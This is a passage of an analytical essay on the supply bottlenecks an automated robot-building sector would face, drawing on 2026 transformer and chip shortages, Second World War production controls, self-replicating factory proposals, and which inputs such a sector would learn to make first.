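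Some customers turned to smaller turbines. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines, which are based on jet engines, and 52 large ones. The small ones are less efficient, but they can arrive two years sooner and be running six months after delivery. Many buyers use them until their large turbines arrive. AI companies have also begun generating their own electricity. In 2024, xAI brought in portable gas turbines for its Memphis data center instead of waiting for a full grid connection. This got the data center running earlier, but when many companies do the same, the shortage moves from grid connections to turbines.

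Others got by with less. Computer buyers chose lower-capacity memory modules, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*. Some PC brands considered going back to GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, but manufacturers were already phasing it out. Utilities can use sensors to run existing transformers closer to their limits. Yao and Dvorkin estimate that if this cut the need for new transformers by 10 percent, the 2030 gap would shrink from 14.5 to 5 percent.

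New technology has been slower to help. GE Vernova is developing solid-state transformers, which use electronics to do part of the work of copper and steel, and two cloud companies are sharing the cost. GE Vernova planned to deliver the first prototype in late 2026 and expected no commercial orders before 2027.

The remaining buyers lost out to richer ones. Dvorkin expects transformers to go first to whoever pays the highest premium, which will often be a data-center company. Utilities that match its bids pass the cost on to households through electricity bills. An enclave could get scarce parts the same way for a while, but it would risk a political reaction from the people who paid the higher prices.

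### What cheap robot labor might change

The suppliers in this boom had to rely on human workers and might have expanded faster with cheap robots. The difference would probably be greatest for transformers, because most large ones are custom-built and workers still wind many of the coils by hand. If robots could do that work, a transformer maker could add shifts without spending years training people. Robots could also help foundries make more turbine castings, although the foundries would still need furnaces and molds.

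Memory plants would benefit much less. They already run day and night with few people on the production line, and their output depends mainly on machines and clean rooms. Robots might build new plants faster, but memory supply would probably remain almost as inelastic over a single year.

Unlike a cloud company, which has no foundry or machine shop, an enclave could make some of the scarce parts itself. That threat might persuade a dominant supplier to expand, or it might discourage one that, like the gear maker considered earlier, needs many years of sales to pay for a factory. Cheap robots would reduce the supplier's risk somewhat, because it could move them to other work if orders fell, but it would still own a specialized building and equipment that nobody needed.

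## Machine tools and scarce metals in Second World War production

The makers of transformers, turbines and memory chips could choose how fast to expand and which customers to supply. During the Second World War, the US government took over many of these decisions from manufacturers. The arms industry, which was small at first, then grew about as fast as the enclave in the earlier examples, using steel, copper, bearings and machine tools from an economy that had been making cars and refrigerators.

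The War Production Board, the agency that ran the war economy, reported annual munitions output at constant prices in *War Production in 1944* (1945). Output was $8.5 billion in 1941, $31.6 billion in 1942, $56.4 billion in 1943 and $61.3 billion in 1944. It grew 3.7-fold in 1942, 1.8-fold in 1943 and 9 percent in 1944. The slowdown in 1944 was partly deliberate, because the armed forces began cutting orders in late 1943.

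### Growth by diversion

The economy as a whole grew much more slowly than war output. Between 1941 and 1943, war output rose from $10 billion to $53 billion in 1939 prices, while all other output fell from $101 billion to $79 billion. About half of the increase in war output therefore came from economic growth and half from cuts elsewhere. War output rose from 9 to 40 percent of the total. A sector that starts at 9 percent of output can double its share only three and a half times before it reaches 100 percent.

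Total consumer spending, adjusted for prices, fell by only about 4 percent from 1941 to 1943, so most of the cut in nonmilitary spending must have come from housing, ordinary business investment and civilian government programs. But consumer spending on durable goods fell by 60 percent. American factories built about 3 million cars in 1941 and only 139 more during the rest of the war, according to the U.S. Department of War. The government had ordered carmakers to stop, which freed metal, machines and skilled workers. By 1944 the military was taking 55 percent of carbon steel, 75 percent of alloy steel and 78 percent of aluminum.

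The economy also had some idle workers, like those in Lewis's model. The Board counted 5 million unemployed in 1941, about 9 percent of the labor force, and 840,000 in 1944. Scholars disagree about how much slack remained when the United States entered the war in December 1941. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, says 5 million people were still out of work. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, considers the economy close to full employment by then.

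### Why machine tools ran short first

Machine tools are the lathes, milling machines and grinders that cut metal to shape. They make parts for weapons and for other machines, including more machine tools. Plants needed them before they could produce tanks or aircraft engines, so a shortage began in 1940, when many new arms plants ordered their equipment at about the same time.

The machine tool industry was tiny in 1938, with about 20,000 workers and $145 million in output, according to *1941 Mechanical Engineering* (2013), a reprinted wartime article. Output rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $450 million in 1940 and $775 million in 1941, according to toolmakers' association figures in Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*. By 1941 the industry employed about 100,000 people. Output per worker had hardly changed since 1938, so toolmakers had grown mainly by hiring. They also contracted work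 out to other shops, and makers of printing presses and hoists began building machine tools.

Toolmakers had to choose between selling new machines and keeping them to expand their own production. Suppose a toolmaker has 100 machines, and each can produce one new machine a year. If the toolmaker sells all the new machines, customers get 100 every year. If it keeps half of them each year, customers get only 50 in the first year, but 75 in the second and about 250 in the fifth. By the end of the fourth year, they have received about as many in total as if the toolmaker had sold everything. Customers who need weapons within three years would prefer the toolmaker to sell everything.

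A toolmaker that expects demand to collapse would also rather sell than expand. Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* reports that most toolmakers resisted pressure to grow in 1940 and wanted to ration their customers instead. Their caution was understandable, because a good lathe can last for decades and in 1942 the industry was on course to do ten normal years' work in one. Output peaked at about $1.3 billion that year and fell to about $0.5 billion in 1944, after the arms plants had most of the tools they needed.

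Even after this expansion, customers had to wait. In December 1942 the Board announced that toolmakers had more than $1 billion of unfilled orders, or nine months' work (Wairarapa Times-Age, *Machine Tools*, 1942). The gas-turbine backlog in 2026 was far longer, at almost six years. Toolmakers had increased their output more than sixfold in three years, a much faster expansion than GE Vernova was planning.

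### From tools to metals, parts and workers

As one input became easier to get, another ran short. Once the arms plants had machine tools, they could use metal faster than smelters and mills could produce it, and metals became the main shortage in 1942. When metals became easier to get in 1943, parts such as bearings, valves, small motors and crankshafts ran short. By 1944 labor was the scarcest input.

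| Year | Machine tools ($ billion) | Aluminum (million pounds) | Refined copper (thousand short tons) | Steel (million short tons) | Synthetic rubber (thousand long tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 0.8 | 807 | 1,296 | 83 | 8 |
| 1942 | 1.3 | 1,413 | 1,402 | 86 | 22 |
| 1943 | 1.2 | 2,361 | 1,402 | 89 | 232 |
| 1944 | 0.5 | 2,179 | 1,313 | 90 | 753 |

The aluminum figures probably include recycled metal, because the Board's report elsewhere puts the 1943 peak at 1.8 billion pounds, about six times the output of 1939. Steel output rose by about a quarter between 1940 and 1941. Alloy steel, which contains metals such as nickel and chromium for extra strength, made up 7.3 million tons of steel shipments in 1944.

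Aluminum output nearly tripled in two years, a growth rate of 0.54 a year, while copper output rose by only 8 percent. Aluminum comes from smelters, which the government could build in a year or two. More copper requires more ore, and new mines usually take much longer to open. To get more from existing mines, the government paid a premium for copper, lead or zinc above a quota and the ordinary capped price for the rest. This made poor ore worth digging without raising the price of every ton. An enclave that dominated a market could use the same pricing, but the premium did little to relieve the copper shortage. The shortage eased mainly because the army needed less small-arms ammunition and, in 1944, because imports rose.

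The country expanded production of the light metals, aluminum and magnesium, too far. By 1944 it had so much aluminum that the government closed about half of the smelting capacity. Magnesium output reached more than ten times its 1941 level before the Board cut it from 42 million pounds a month to a planned 7.5 million.

Saving scarce metals also created new shortages. Manufacturers replaced tin, zinc and aluminum with lead because it was plentiful. The government's lead stockpile then fell from 265,000 tons in April 1943 to 90,000 at the end of 1944, about a month's supply. Lumber and textiles went from plentiful to scarce for similar reasons, and because workers in those industries left for better-paid jobs.

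Rubber was the one strategic material for which the United States had essentially no domestic source, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all the natural supply. The country then relied largely on a stockpile of 633,000 tons while it built a synthetic rubber industry. By the start of 1944, when synthetic output was large, only 140,000 tons remained. An enclave that lost its foreign supply of magnets or chips might need a similar stockpile, which it would have to buy before the cutoff.

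### Priority ratings and the Controlled Materials Plan

The government capped metal prices, so buyers could not simply outbid one another. Officials initially gave each contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. The ratings ran from A-1 to A-10, followed by ten grades of B and ten of C.

*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how this system broke down. An official who gave every contract an A-1 rating could not be blamed if one was late. Contractors could rate the orders they placed with their own suppliers, and they chose A-1 too. If a mill can make 100 tons of steel and has A-1 orders for 150, it can no longer use the rating to decide which orders to fill. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added higher ones, but officials and contractors had the same reasons to overuse the new ratings.

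Ratings could also shut out newcomers. According to the congressional report *Machine-Tool Shortages*, a small manufacturer during the Korean War needed the right machine tool to bid for a defense contract, but needed a defense contract to get the tool.

In 1942 the Board tried the Production Requirements Plan. Each manufacturer reported its orders and stocks, and the Board decided how much of a long list of materials it could buy. The Board had too few people to make so many decisions. In November it announced a simpler system, the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum. The plan worked in four steps:

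1. Each agency that ordered goods, such as the Navy, calculated how much of each metal its program needed.
2. The Board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed quantity.
3. The agency cut its program to fit and divided its metal among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed allotment numbers, which worked like ration tickets, down to their suppliers. The suppliers used them to order metal from the mills.

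The plan began with seven such agencies and had fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943). Unlike a rating, an allotment limited the total. In the fourth quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, 27.5 percent more than the expected supply, and received allotments for 16.9 million. Allotting three metals was enough to limit the whole program, because an agency that got less steel had to build fewer tanks and so needed fewer bearings and workers.

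Landon-Lane and Rockoff dispute the view of many historians that the plan was responsible for the near-doubling of munitions output from 1942 to 1943. By their monthly figures, output was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Growth in output sped up in January 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943. Between those dates, it sped up in only one of the categories of munitions they tested, ammunition. Agencies passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel they received in the third quarter of 1943, which suggests that steel was no longer very scarce. In their view, munitions were late mainly because the plants took time to build.

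The timing makes it hard to believe that the plan caused the boom, but it may have prevented some waste. The War Production Board noted that iron castings for engines and trucks were outside the plan, and that unfilled orders for them piled up as orders for rolled steel had before the plan. But the Board was judging its own work, and the foundries were also short of workers.

### Growth before and after the shock

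Denain and Rivière compare how fast output of several products grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. The table gives their wartime figures and the doubling times calculated from them.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.1 years | 8 months |
| US tanks | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 9 months | 6 months |
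| Soviet tanks | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber | none | 4.65-fold | – | 5 months |

Weapons output thus grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before the shock. If robot production sped up by the same factor at the end of 2027, manufacturers would be building 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, several times their cautious forecast based on factories and parts.

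The wartime rates show how fast output of a finished product can grow when the government diverts inputs to it, but they are a poor guide to how fast the supply of those inputs can grow. The Board valued aircraft output at $1.8 billion in 1941 and $13 billion in 1943, a sevenfold increase, with less than three times as much aluminum. Synthetic rubber comes closer to an industry built from scratch, and building it took about four years.

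Still, informed people underestimated what was possible. In May 1940, President Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 planes. According to Ilzetzki, the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets calculated that the country could not do it. In 1944 alone, it built 96,000. Counts of present capacity, like those for reducers and copper, could also understate what is possible if other users gave up enough of their supply.

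### Did pressure make factories more productive?

If suppliers learn to get more from the same workers and machines when orders surge, an enclave could grow for longer before it ran short of supplies. The economists Alexander Field and Ethan Ilzetzki seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether suppliers did this in the Second World War.

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, measures total factor productivity, the output from a given combination of labor and capital, across all of American manufacturing. This productivity fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, or about 10 percent in all. It was still falling in 1945, and by 1948, with peacetime production restored, it was about 9 percent below its 1941 level.

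Field blames the fall in productivity on the sudden change in what factories made. A workforce that knew how to build cars had to learn to build tanks, and then to build cars again. According to a Bunk review of his work, shortages and hoarding also left capacity idle at times. His productivity estimates depend on how much capital manufacturers had. In *The Economic Consequences of US Mobilization for the Second World War*, he includes government-owned plants and argues that his figures probably understate the growth in capital. If so, productivity fell even more than he estimates.

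Ilzetzki studies the aircraft industry using monthly reports from 61 plants that made 83 models on 204 production lines. The reports give the hours of work that went into the last plane each line delivered that month. The government gave more orders to plants it expected to do well, so a simple comparison of orders and productivity would be misleading. Ilzetzki therefore uses the output of the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers, at all other plants to estimate demand. The number of bombers the country needed depended on military strategy, not on the efficiency of any one plant.

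A 1 percent increase in demand raised a line's productivity by about a third of a percent on average. The gains were 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that used their workers and machines most intensively at the start of the war. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". Busy plants were more likely to replace custom work with production lines, moved about 10 percent of their production hours to outside suppliers, and limited absenteeism better.

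Both findings can be right. Ilzetzki compares production lines that already made planes, so he doesn't count what the economy lost when other factories switched to war work. He also compares lines that faced more demand with lines that faced less, which leaves out problems that affected all of them, such as a national shortage of parts. Kuznets's wartime estimates fit both accounts. He judged that war industries in early 1943 were only about 75 percent as efficient as similar peacetime industries had been in 1939, but that they were catching up.

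If Ilzetzki's estimate held for large changes, a doubling of demand would raise productivity by about 26 percent, and the plant would need 59 percent more labor and capital instead of 100 percent more. That would help an enclave considerably, but a modern memory plant probably has much less room for improvement than aircraft makers had in 1941, when they still built planes almost by hand.

Field's result suggests that an enclave should avoid making suppliers switch products. It would lose less by ordering more of a standard gear than by asking a car-parts factory to make a new type. Frequent redesigns would be costly too, even if AI made the design work itself almost free. The wartime air force agreed to buy standard models and adapted them later in separate workshops, so the main production lines could keep running.

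### What an enclave could copy

The largest difference is that an enclave can't order anyone to stop making cars. To get four-fifths of a metal in fixed supply, it would have to bid the price up until other users cut their purchases by 80 percent. If their price elasticity of demand is 0.5, the price would have to rise 25-fold. The wartime government avoided such increases by capping prices and rationing the metal.

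An enclave could get similar help if a government considered it vital, perhaps because a rival country was building one. Americans accepted the loss of new cars during a war that lasted less than four years for them, but they might be less patient with a decade of shortages that benefited robot factories and their owners. Support from several agencies could also bring back the trouble with A-1 ratings, unless one agency had the authority to add up the demands and cut them to match supply.

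Money can replace some of the state's other powers. The federal government paid for nearly two-thirds of new plants and equipment in 1942 and 1943, and it let private owners of war plants write off the cost against tax over five years. This meant the government carried much of the risk that the plants would be useless after the war. An enclave with rich investors could take on the same risk for its suppliers.

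The enclave would also have to keep its orders steady. In the summer of 1944, American aircraft companies expected an early peace and cut their orders for aluminum sheet, so the mills let workers go. When Germany counterattacked in December and the military wanted more planes, raw aluminum was plentiful, but the mills could not rehire fast enough to roll it.

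## Which inputs an automated sector would learn to make first

An enclave cannot take steel and copper from carmakers as a wartime government can, so to grow faster than its suppliers it has to make more of its own inputs. If outside supply is fixed, raising the self-made share from 90 to 99 percent lets the enclave grow tenfold, or 3.3 more doublings.

Cutting the bought-in share from u to v allows log₂(u/v) more doublings. Going from 50 to 75 percent self-made adds one doubling, as does going from 98 to 99 percent. The last few percent therefore allow as many doublings as the first half, and they usually include the parts that are hardest to make.

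This arithmetic treats all outside goods as interchangeable, which is reasonable when the enclave is short of money. If chips are 35 percent of the import bill, learning to make everything else gains only 1.5 doublings. But if the enclave cannot get enough reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, making its own castings doesn't help. Learning to make reducers removes that limit, even if they are a tiny part of the bill.

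### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980, a NASA summer study designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. The factory would start from a 100-ton "seed" and make 100 tons of its own components a year (Freitas and Zachary, 1981). Robots would mine the soil and melt some of it into paving slabs. A chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and automated workshops would turn them into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The seed could not be much smaller, because some equipment can't be scaled down in proportion to the rest of the factory. The smallest practical version of one chemical plant, for example, weighs about a ton.

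The study measured closure, or the self-made share, by chemical element. For each element n, it calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process per kilogram of new factory:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

To supply an element, each kilogram of factory requires Oₙ/(IₙEₙ) kilograms of lunar soil, where Oₙ is the element's share of the factory's weight, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the study assumed to be 93 percent. Lunar soil is 13.2 percent iron, so a factory that is 40 percent iron needs 3.3 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. If the factory were also 1 percent copper, it would need about 750 kg, because copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil. A factory that processed only 3.3 kg per kilogram would get all its iron and almost none of its copper, but its closure could still be close to 99 percent.

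| Assumed mix of materials | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of factory for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US consumption of materials, excluding fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industry, in more detail | 84 | 2,984 kg |

With any of these mixes, 2 to 14 kg of soil is enough for 90 percent closure. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) therefore suggests that importing the last 5 to 10 percent from Earth may be cheaper. These imports, which engineers call "vitamins", include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

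The percentages show only whether the soil contains the right elements, and turning those elements into a bearing is much harder. They also count weight, because launching things to the Moon is expensive. Weight matters less to an enclave on Earth, which can buy copper by the ton but may struggle to get a few kilograms of chips. Even by weight, the lunar factory's "vitamins", the inputs it can't make itself, are substantial. In the study's fastest growth scenario, the factory makes about a million tons a year after ten years. At 95 percent closure, it would need 50,000 tons a year from Earth.

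Freitas and Zachary also give a test for whether the list of parts ever ends. If making each part requires, on average, more than one new part that the factory does not already make, the list never ends. If that average, r, is below 1, a list of N parts eventually grows to N/(1 − r). To make all 360 kinds of bought-in parts in the first example's robot, the enclave would have to learn to make 720 kinds if r is 0.5, and 3,600 if r is 0.9. Nobody has measured r for a real industry. The list also has to include tools, because *Are self replicating machines feasible* defines full closure to cover every tool needed to make the components.

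### The RepRap printer

RepRap is a 3D printer that can print parts for more printers. *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, a thesis on the first version, estimated that a redesign could raise the share of its own parts the printer could make to 67 percent, and that three new tool heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer, could raise it to 94 percent. The thesis predicted that motors, cable, heating elements and some electronics would remain out of reach until the far future. The RepRap project puts the share at 70 percent and plans to print circuits next, but not yet chips. One later design reached 73 percent by volume, partly because its inventor replaced belts and bearings with printed gears. An enclave could likewise redesign its machines to avoid some of the parts it cannot make.

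Such percentages depend on what counts as a part. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) proposes comparing the complexity of the whole machine with that of the parts it receives. By this measure, a robot that snaps together bought motors, sensors and processors adds very little complexity. Freitas and Gilbreath mention an extreme case, a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into a robot that is otherwise complete.

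*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRap 3D printers after two and a half years. If they all descended from one machine, the number doubled every two and a half months. But the printers did not spread mainly by copying themselves. Almost no owners printed other printers, because mass-produced ones were much cheaper, according to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016). An enclave may also do better to buy some parts that it could make.

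### The Autofac

Carl Feynman's proposal in *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* is more ambitious. The Autofac would be a metal shed a meter across, weighing about 50 kg, with the following equipment at a fifth of normal size:

- a two-armed robot 30 cm tall
- a computer-controlled mill and lathe, with lathe attachments for winding motors and rolling screw threads
- a tool grinder that can also make ball bearings
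- a heat-treating oven
- a rotary axis for cutting gears
- machines for drawing wire and rolling sheet metal
- a press and precision hand tools

Feynman estimates that a machinist would need about a year to build a copy of a full-size machine shop. Tools a fifth as large finish a part five times as fast. A robot gains another factor of four by working day and night, but loses a factor of two because it is clumsier than a person. The copying time is then 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks. If the machinist needed five years instead of one, the robot's copying time would be six months.

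Each copy of an Autofac starts as a 60 kg package that is 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else. Once the Autofacs have their own steel, people would supply only a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, with the electronics, copper wire, insulation, abrasives and other things an Autofac cannot make. That is roughly the 1.2 kg of "everything else", so the figure seems to leave out the 3.6 kg of lubricant and cutting fluid.

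Feynman imagines placing the first Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, which has iron ore, constant wind and few people. The Autofacs would number a thousand after one year and a billion after three, and they would build windmills and steel mills. One steel mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs, so a billion would need about 67,000 mills, as well as a billion starter packs.

Because the number of Autofacs doubles every five weeks, half of the billion packs would have to arrive in the last five weeks, about four times the rate at which the world makes smartphones. Feynman thinks the motors need rare-earth magnets. If magnets were a fifth of each pack's weight, the packs would use nearly a year of world output. The Autofac's suppliers would therefore have to grow almost as fast as the Autofacs themselves.

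A commenter objected that the starter pack contains much more of the work than its weight suggests, and thought sale value or the number of workers involved would be a better measure. Steel is easy to shape, so a billion machines that mostly shape steel would be worth far less than a quick estimate implies. If the machines also began making the contents of the pack, they would have to do the hard part of industrial production.

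Feynman replied that the proportions had surprised him too. He had scaled them from the whole US economy, and 2 percent seemed reasonable for machine tools in a metal box. But he agreed that the pack was "far more valuable per kilogram". He defended the weight estimate but did not answer the objection about value. Another commenter pointed out that American figures may understate the need for electronics, since the country depends on Taiwan and China for so many of them.

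Other comments add to the list of inputs. Feynman would replace carbide cutting tools with hardened steel ones, but good tool steel contains uncommon metals and is difficult to work with. Motor cores consist of many thin steel plates, which would take far too long to mill one by one. A lathe and mill cannot easily make the dies for drawing wire. One commenter estimated that excellent engineers would need 100 to 1,000 engineer-years to develop a system for making almost any metal part, not including circuit boards, plastics and furnace linings. AI could probably supply a thousand engineer-years quickly, though experiments on real machines would take longer.

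A third commenter wanted a system a thousand times larger, with room for lubricant plants and more kinds of alloy. Feynman preferred the small version because it copies itself sooner. By his figures, two years of growth would produce 50,000 tons of Autofacs but only 100 tons of full-size machine shops. The small system keeps that advantage only while starter packs keep arriving. With a fixed supply, the larger system could eventually overtake it because it would need fewer outside parts per ton.

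### A make-or-buy rule

Suppose an enclave's import bill is M dollars a year, and one input accounts for a share b of it. For each dollar's worth of that input at today's price, let

- p be the price the enclave expects to pay in future,
- c be the cost of making it with the enclave's own resources,
- f be the cost of further inputs that it would have to buy to make it.

Making the input then saves p − c − f per dollar. The enclave needs L years to learn how and build a plant, and it looks N years ahead. Its purchases grow at the same rate as the rest of the enclave, so the saving grows too. But the money spent on learning, F, could have bought ordinary equipment that would also have grown at that rate. The growth rate cancels out, and making the input is worthwhile if

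(N − L) × b × M × (p − c − f) > F

The smallest efficient plant affects both F and c. If the enclave needs only a tenth of a plant's output and cannot sell the rest, the equipment cost per part is about ten times as high as at full output. If f is greater than p, the enclave spends more on importing the further inputs than it saves by no longer importing the part.

The next table applies the rule to three inputs, using an import bill of $1 billion and a horizon of eight years. All the figures are illustrative.

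| | Castings | Reducers | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought per year | $100 million | $100 million | $350 million |
| Expected price, p | 1.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Own cost, c | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Further inputs, f | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Years to learn, L | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Most the enclave should spend on learning | $210 million | $700 million | $105 million |

The enclave should start making castings and reducers immediately if a foundry and a gear plant cost less than these sums. A modern chip plant costs about $20 billion. At these prices, the enclave's import bill would have to grow about 190-fold (7.6 doublings) before making chips was worthwhile. If chip prices rose fivefold, as memory prices did in 2025–2026, the bill would have to grow only 17-fold.

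The rule needs two adjustments. If the enclave has idle machines because it cannot afford imported parts, c is close to zero. If an input is about to become physically scarce, its market price understates its value, so the enclave should start the project at least L years before the turning point, even if it looks unprofitable at current prices.

By the earlier estimate, after 9.6 years an enclave that doubles every year would need half the chips the world sells. If learning to make chips takes seven years, the enclave has to start in year 3, much earlier than the rule suggests. Export controls could require an even earlier start.

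### A likely order

The next table gives a rough order in which the enclave might begin making each input in quantity. The shares and times are guesses. The last column shows how many doublings the enclave has gained by then if its import budget is fixed, ignoring the further inputs.

| Input | Share of import bill | Years to learn | Smallest efficient plant | What it still has to buy | Doublings gained |
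|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castings | 10% | 1 | small foundry | metal, furnace linings | 0.2 |
| Motors | 10% | 1 | medium factory | magnets, electrical steel, copper | 0.3 |
| Ordinary machine tools | 15% | 2 | workshop | bearings, controllers, cutting tools | 0.6 |
| Power electronics | 10% | 2 | medium factory, plus a simple chip plant | silicon wafers, capacitors | 0.9 |
| Reducers | 10% | 3 | medium factory | grinding machines, special steel | 1.2 |
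| Precision bearings | 5% | 3 | large factory | very pure steel, grinding machines | 1.3 |
| Magnets | 5% | 5 | chemical and metal plant | rare-earth ore, special furnaces | 1.5 |
| Advanced chips | 35% | 7 or more | very large plant | lithography machines, pure chemicals | – |

Castings come first because a small foundry can be efficient and its products are heavy to ship. Vernon writes in *Manufacturing and the US Economy* that making molds and dies can take months, and that a production run may need hundreds of thousands of parts to recover the cost. But manufacturers can now 3D-print casting molds, and laser cutting can replace stamping. Vernon also reports that small-batch shops may use their equipment only 10 to 20 percent of the time, largely because of slow setup and poor planning. Software can raise this to nearly 100 percent, which would allow smaller plants to make many metal parts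 efficiently.

An automated sector would also learn to make motors early. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* describes the servo motors in robots as not especially difficult to build, though making them reliably in large numbers takes skill. Most big robot makers already produce their own.

The enclave should start making machine tools early because it needs them to make almost everything else. It could begin with ordinary lathes and mills and keep buying the precision grinders that finish gears and bearings. Similarly, it could soon assemble the power electronics that control motors, but the power switches in them are semiconductors, which it could make in an older and simpler kind of chip plant.

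Reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, take longer to learn to make, but they are the scarcest robot part, so the enclave should start on them in the first year. According to SemiAnalysis, gearboxes are the largest single cost in an industrial robot, at 14 percent, and the Japanese company Nabtesco makes nearly 60 percent of those for medium and large robots. Many orders are for custom designs, and Nabtesco made its first cycloidal gear in 1980.

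An enclave can put off making precision bearings. They are cheap and easy to store, so it could buy several years' supply in advance. It could also redesign its machines, as one commenter on the Autofac proposed, to use hydraulic drives, which need fewer motors and gears, and bearings that float on pressurized oil instead of rolling on hardened balls. These designs use more energy but replace several hard-to-make parts with pumps and seals.

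Magnets are near the end of the sequence because making them from ore takes about a dozen complex steps. SemiAnalysis notes that the US company MP Materials reached early production within a few years of starting construction, but expects high-volume capacity to take five to ten years. In the meantime, an enclave could use motors without rare-earth magnets.

As the last column shows, if money is the limit, the seven new industries let the enclave keep doubling yearly for only another year and a half, because it must still buy chips. It could gain as much by spending less on chips, for instance by having one large computer control many simple machines. The seven industries are more valuable if the limit is physical supply, since each one removes a separate shortage.

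### Latin America and East Asia

Countries that replaced imports with their own products faced similar choices. In *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways one industry leads to another. A car plant creates demand for steel and tires, which he called a backward linkage. A steel mill makes it easier to start a machinery industry, which he called a forward linkage. Among the industries he compared, iron and steel had the most linkages of both kinds combined. He also observed that investors can judge the size of a market from its imports, so a local plant becomes attractive once imports exceed the output of the smallest efficient plant. The make-or-buy rule includes the same condition.

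After the Second World War, Brazil, Argentina, Chile and other Latin American countries put high tariffs on consumer goods to encourage local production. Factories used imported machines to assemble cars and refrigerators from imported parts. The import bill often did not fall much, because the countries now imported parts and machinery instead of finished goods. It also became harder to cut, since a shortage of foreign currency could now stop the factories. In the rule's terms, f was high. Many plants were far too small. In the early 1960s, about 20 companies in Chile together assembled fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year, when one efficient plant could make 100,000.

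Hirschman observed in 1968 that manufacturers who used imported materials often opposed efforts to produce them locally, because they feared worse quality and a local monopoly. The same opposition could arise in an enclave of many firms. A robot maker would not want to be the first customer for an untested gear, even if the enclave as a whole would benefit.

South Korea and Taiwan also protected their new industries, but pushed them to export, which let plants reach an efficient size sooner. South Korea's Pohang steelworks opened in 1973 with a capacity of about 1 million tons a year and reached about 9 million a decade later. Taiwan's Formosa Plastics opened in 1957 with a plant that made only 4 tons of PVC a day. The plant was too small to compete and had few local customers, so the founder started a second company to turn the PVC into finished products. An enclave could similarly expand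 its use of a part to keep the first factory that makes it running at full capacity.

South Korea's history mostly fits the proposed order, with steel and simple machinery coming before precision equipment. It has had a trade deficit with Japan every year since 1965, largely because it still buys Japanese machinery, components and materials. Chips are the exception, because Samsung produced its first 64-kilobit memory chips in 1983, using a licensed American design and imported machines, long before South Korea could make most of the equipment. An enclave that could buy chipmaking tools might also make chips earlier than the table suggests, but it would still depend on the few companies that make the tools.

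### Chinese robot parts

China's robot industry is the closest precedent for the parts in the table. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese firms' share of the domestic robot market rose from 30 percent in 2020 to nearly half within about five years. They caught up in cheaper robots first, then moved into more advanced ones. Among parts, Chinese companies came to dominate magnets, which they also sold to makers of cars and electronics, while Japan kept its lead in large gearboxes. A country with many customers for magnets can learn to make them earlier than an enclave that needs them only for itself.

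Leaderdrive, a Chinese company founded in 2003, set out to make strain wave reducers, which Japan's Harmonic Drive had been making for decades. Fourteen years later, it had made more than 100,000 and held 90 percent of the Chinese market, according to SemiAnalysis, though that share seems high if it includes imports. The three years in the table are optimistic by comparison. Leaderdrive began with a much smaller market and no AI engineers, but an enclave that doubled every year would grow 16,000-fold in 14 years.

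Buying an experienced manufacturer could save much of that time. The Chinese appliance maker Midea took over the German robot maker KUKA in 2016. An enclave that bought a reducer company would get its designs, machines and staff, and could focus on building more factories. Governments might not allow such a purchase. Germany, for example, tightened its takeover rules after the KUKA sale.

A country can use many robots without learning to make their parts. South Korea has one of the most automated workforces in the world but imports about 60 percent of the components in its industrial robots. Nearby suppliers seem to help more. When the American camera maker GoPro developed a drone, each new version took several weeks because its factories were overseas. Its Chinese rival DJI could get parts from other companies in Shenzhen within hours. An enclave in Shenzhen would probably learn faster than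 one on Baffin Island, but it would have less reason to make parts it could buy locally.

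## Whether the human economy can buy the output

An enclave does not need customers for most of what it makes. In the $10 billion example, it has to sell a tenth of each year's output to pay for imported parts, plus enough to cover any cash its owners take out. If the owners took out cash worth 2 percent of the equipment's value each year, sales would have to be nearly a fifth larger, and the enclave would grow by 98 percent a year instead of 100.

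### How much it would have to sell

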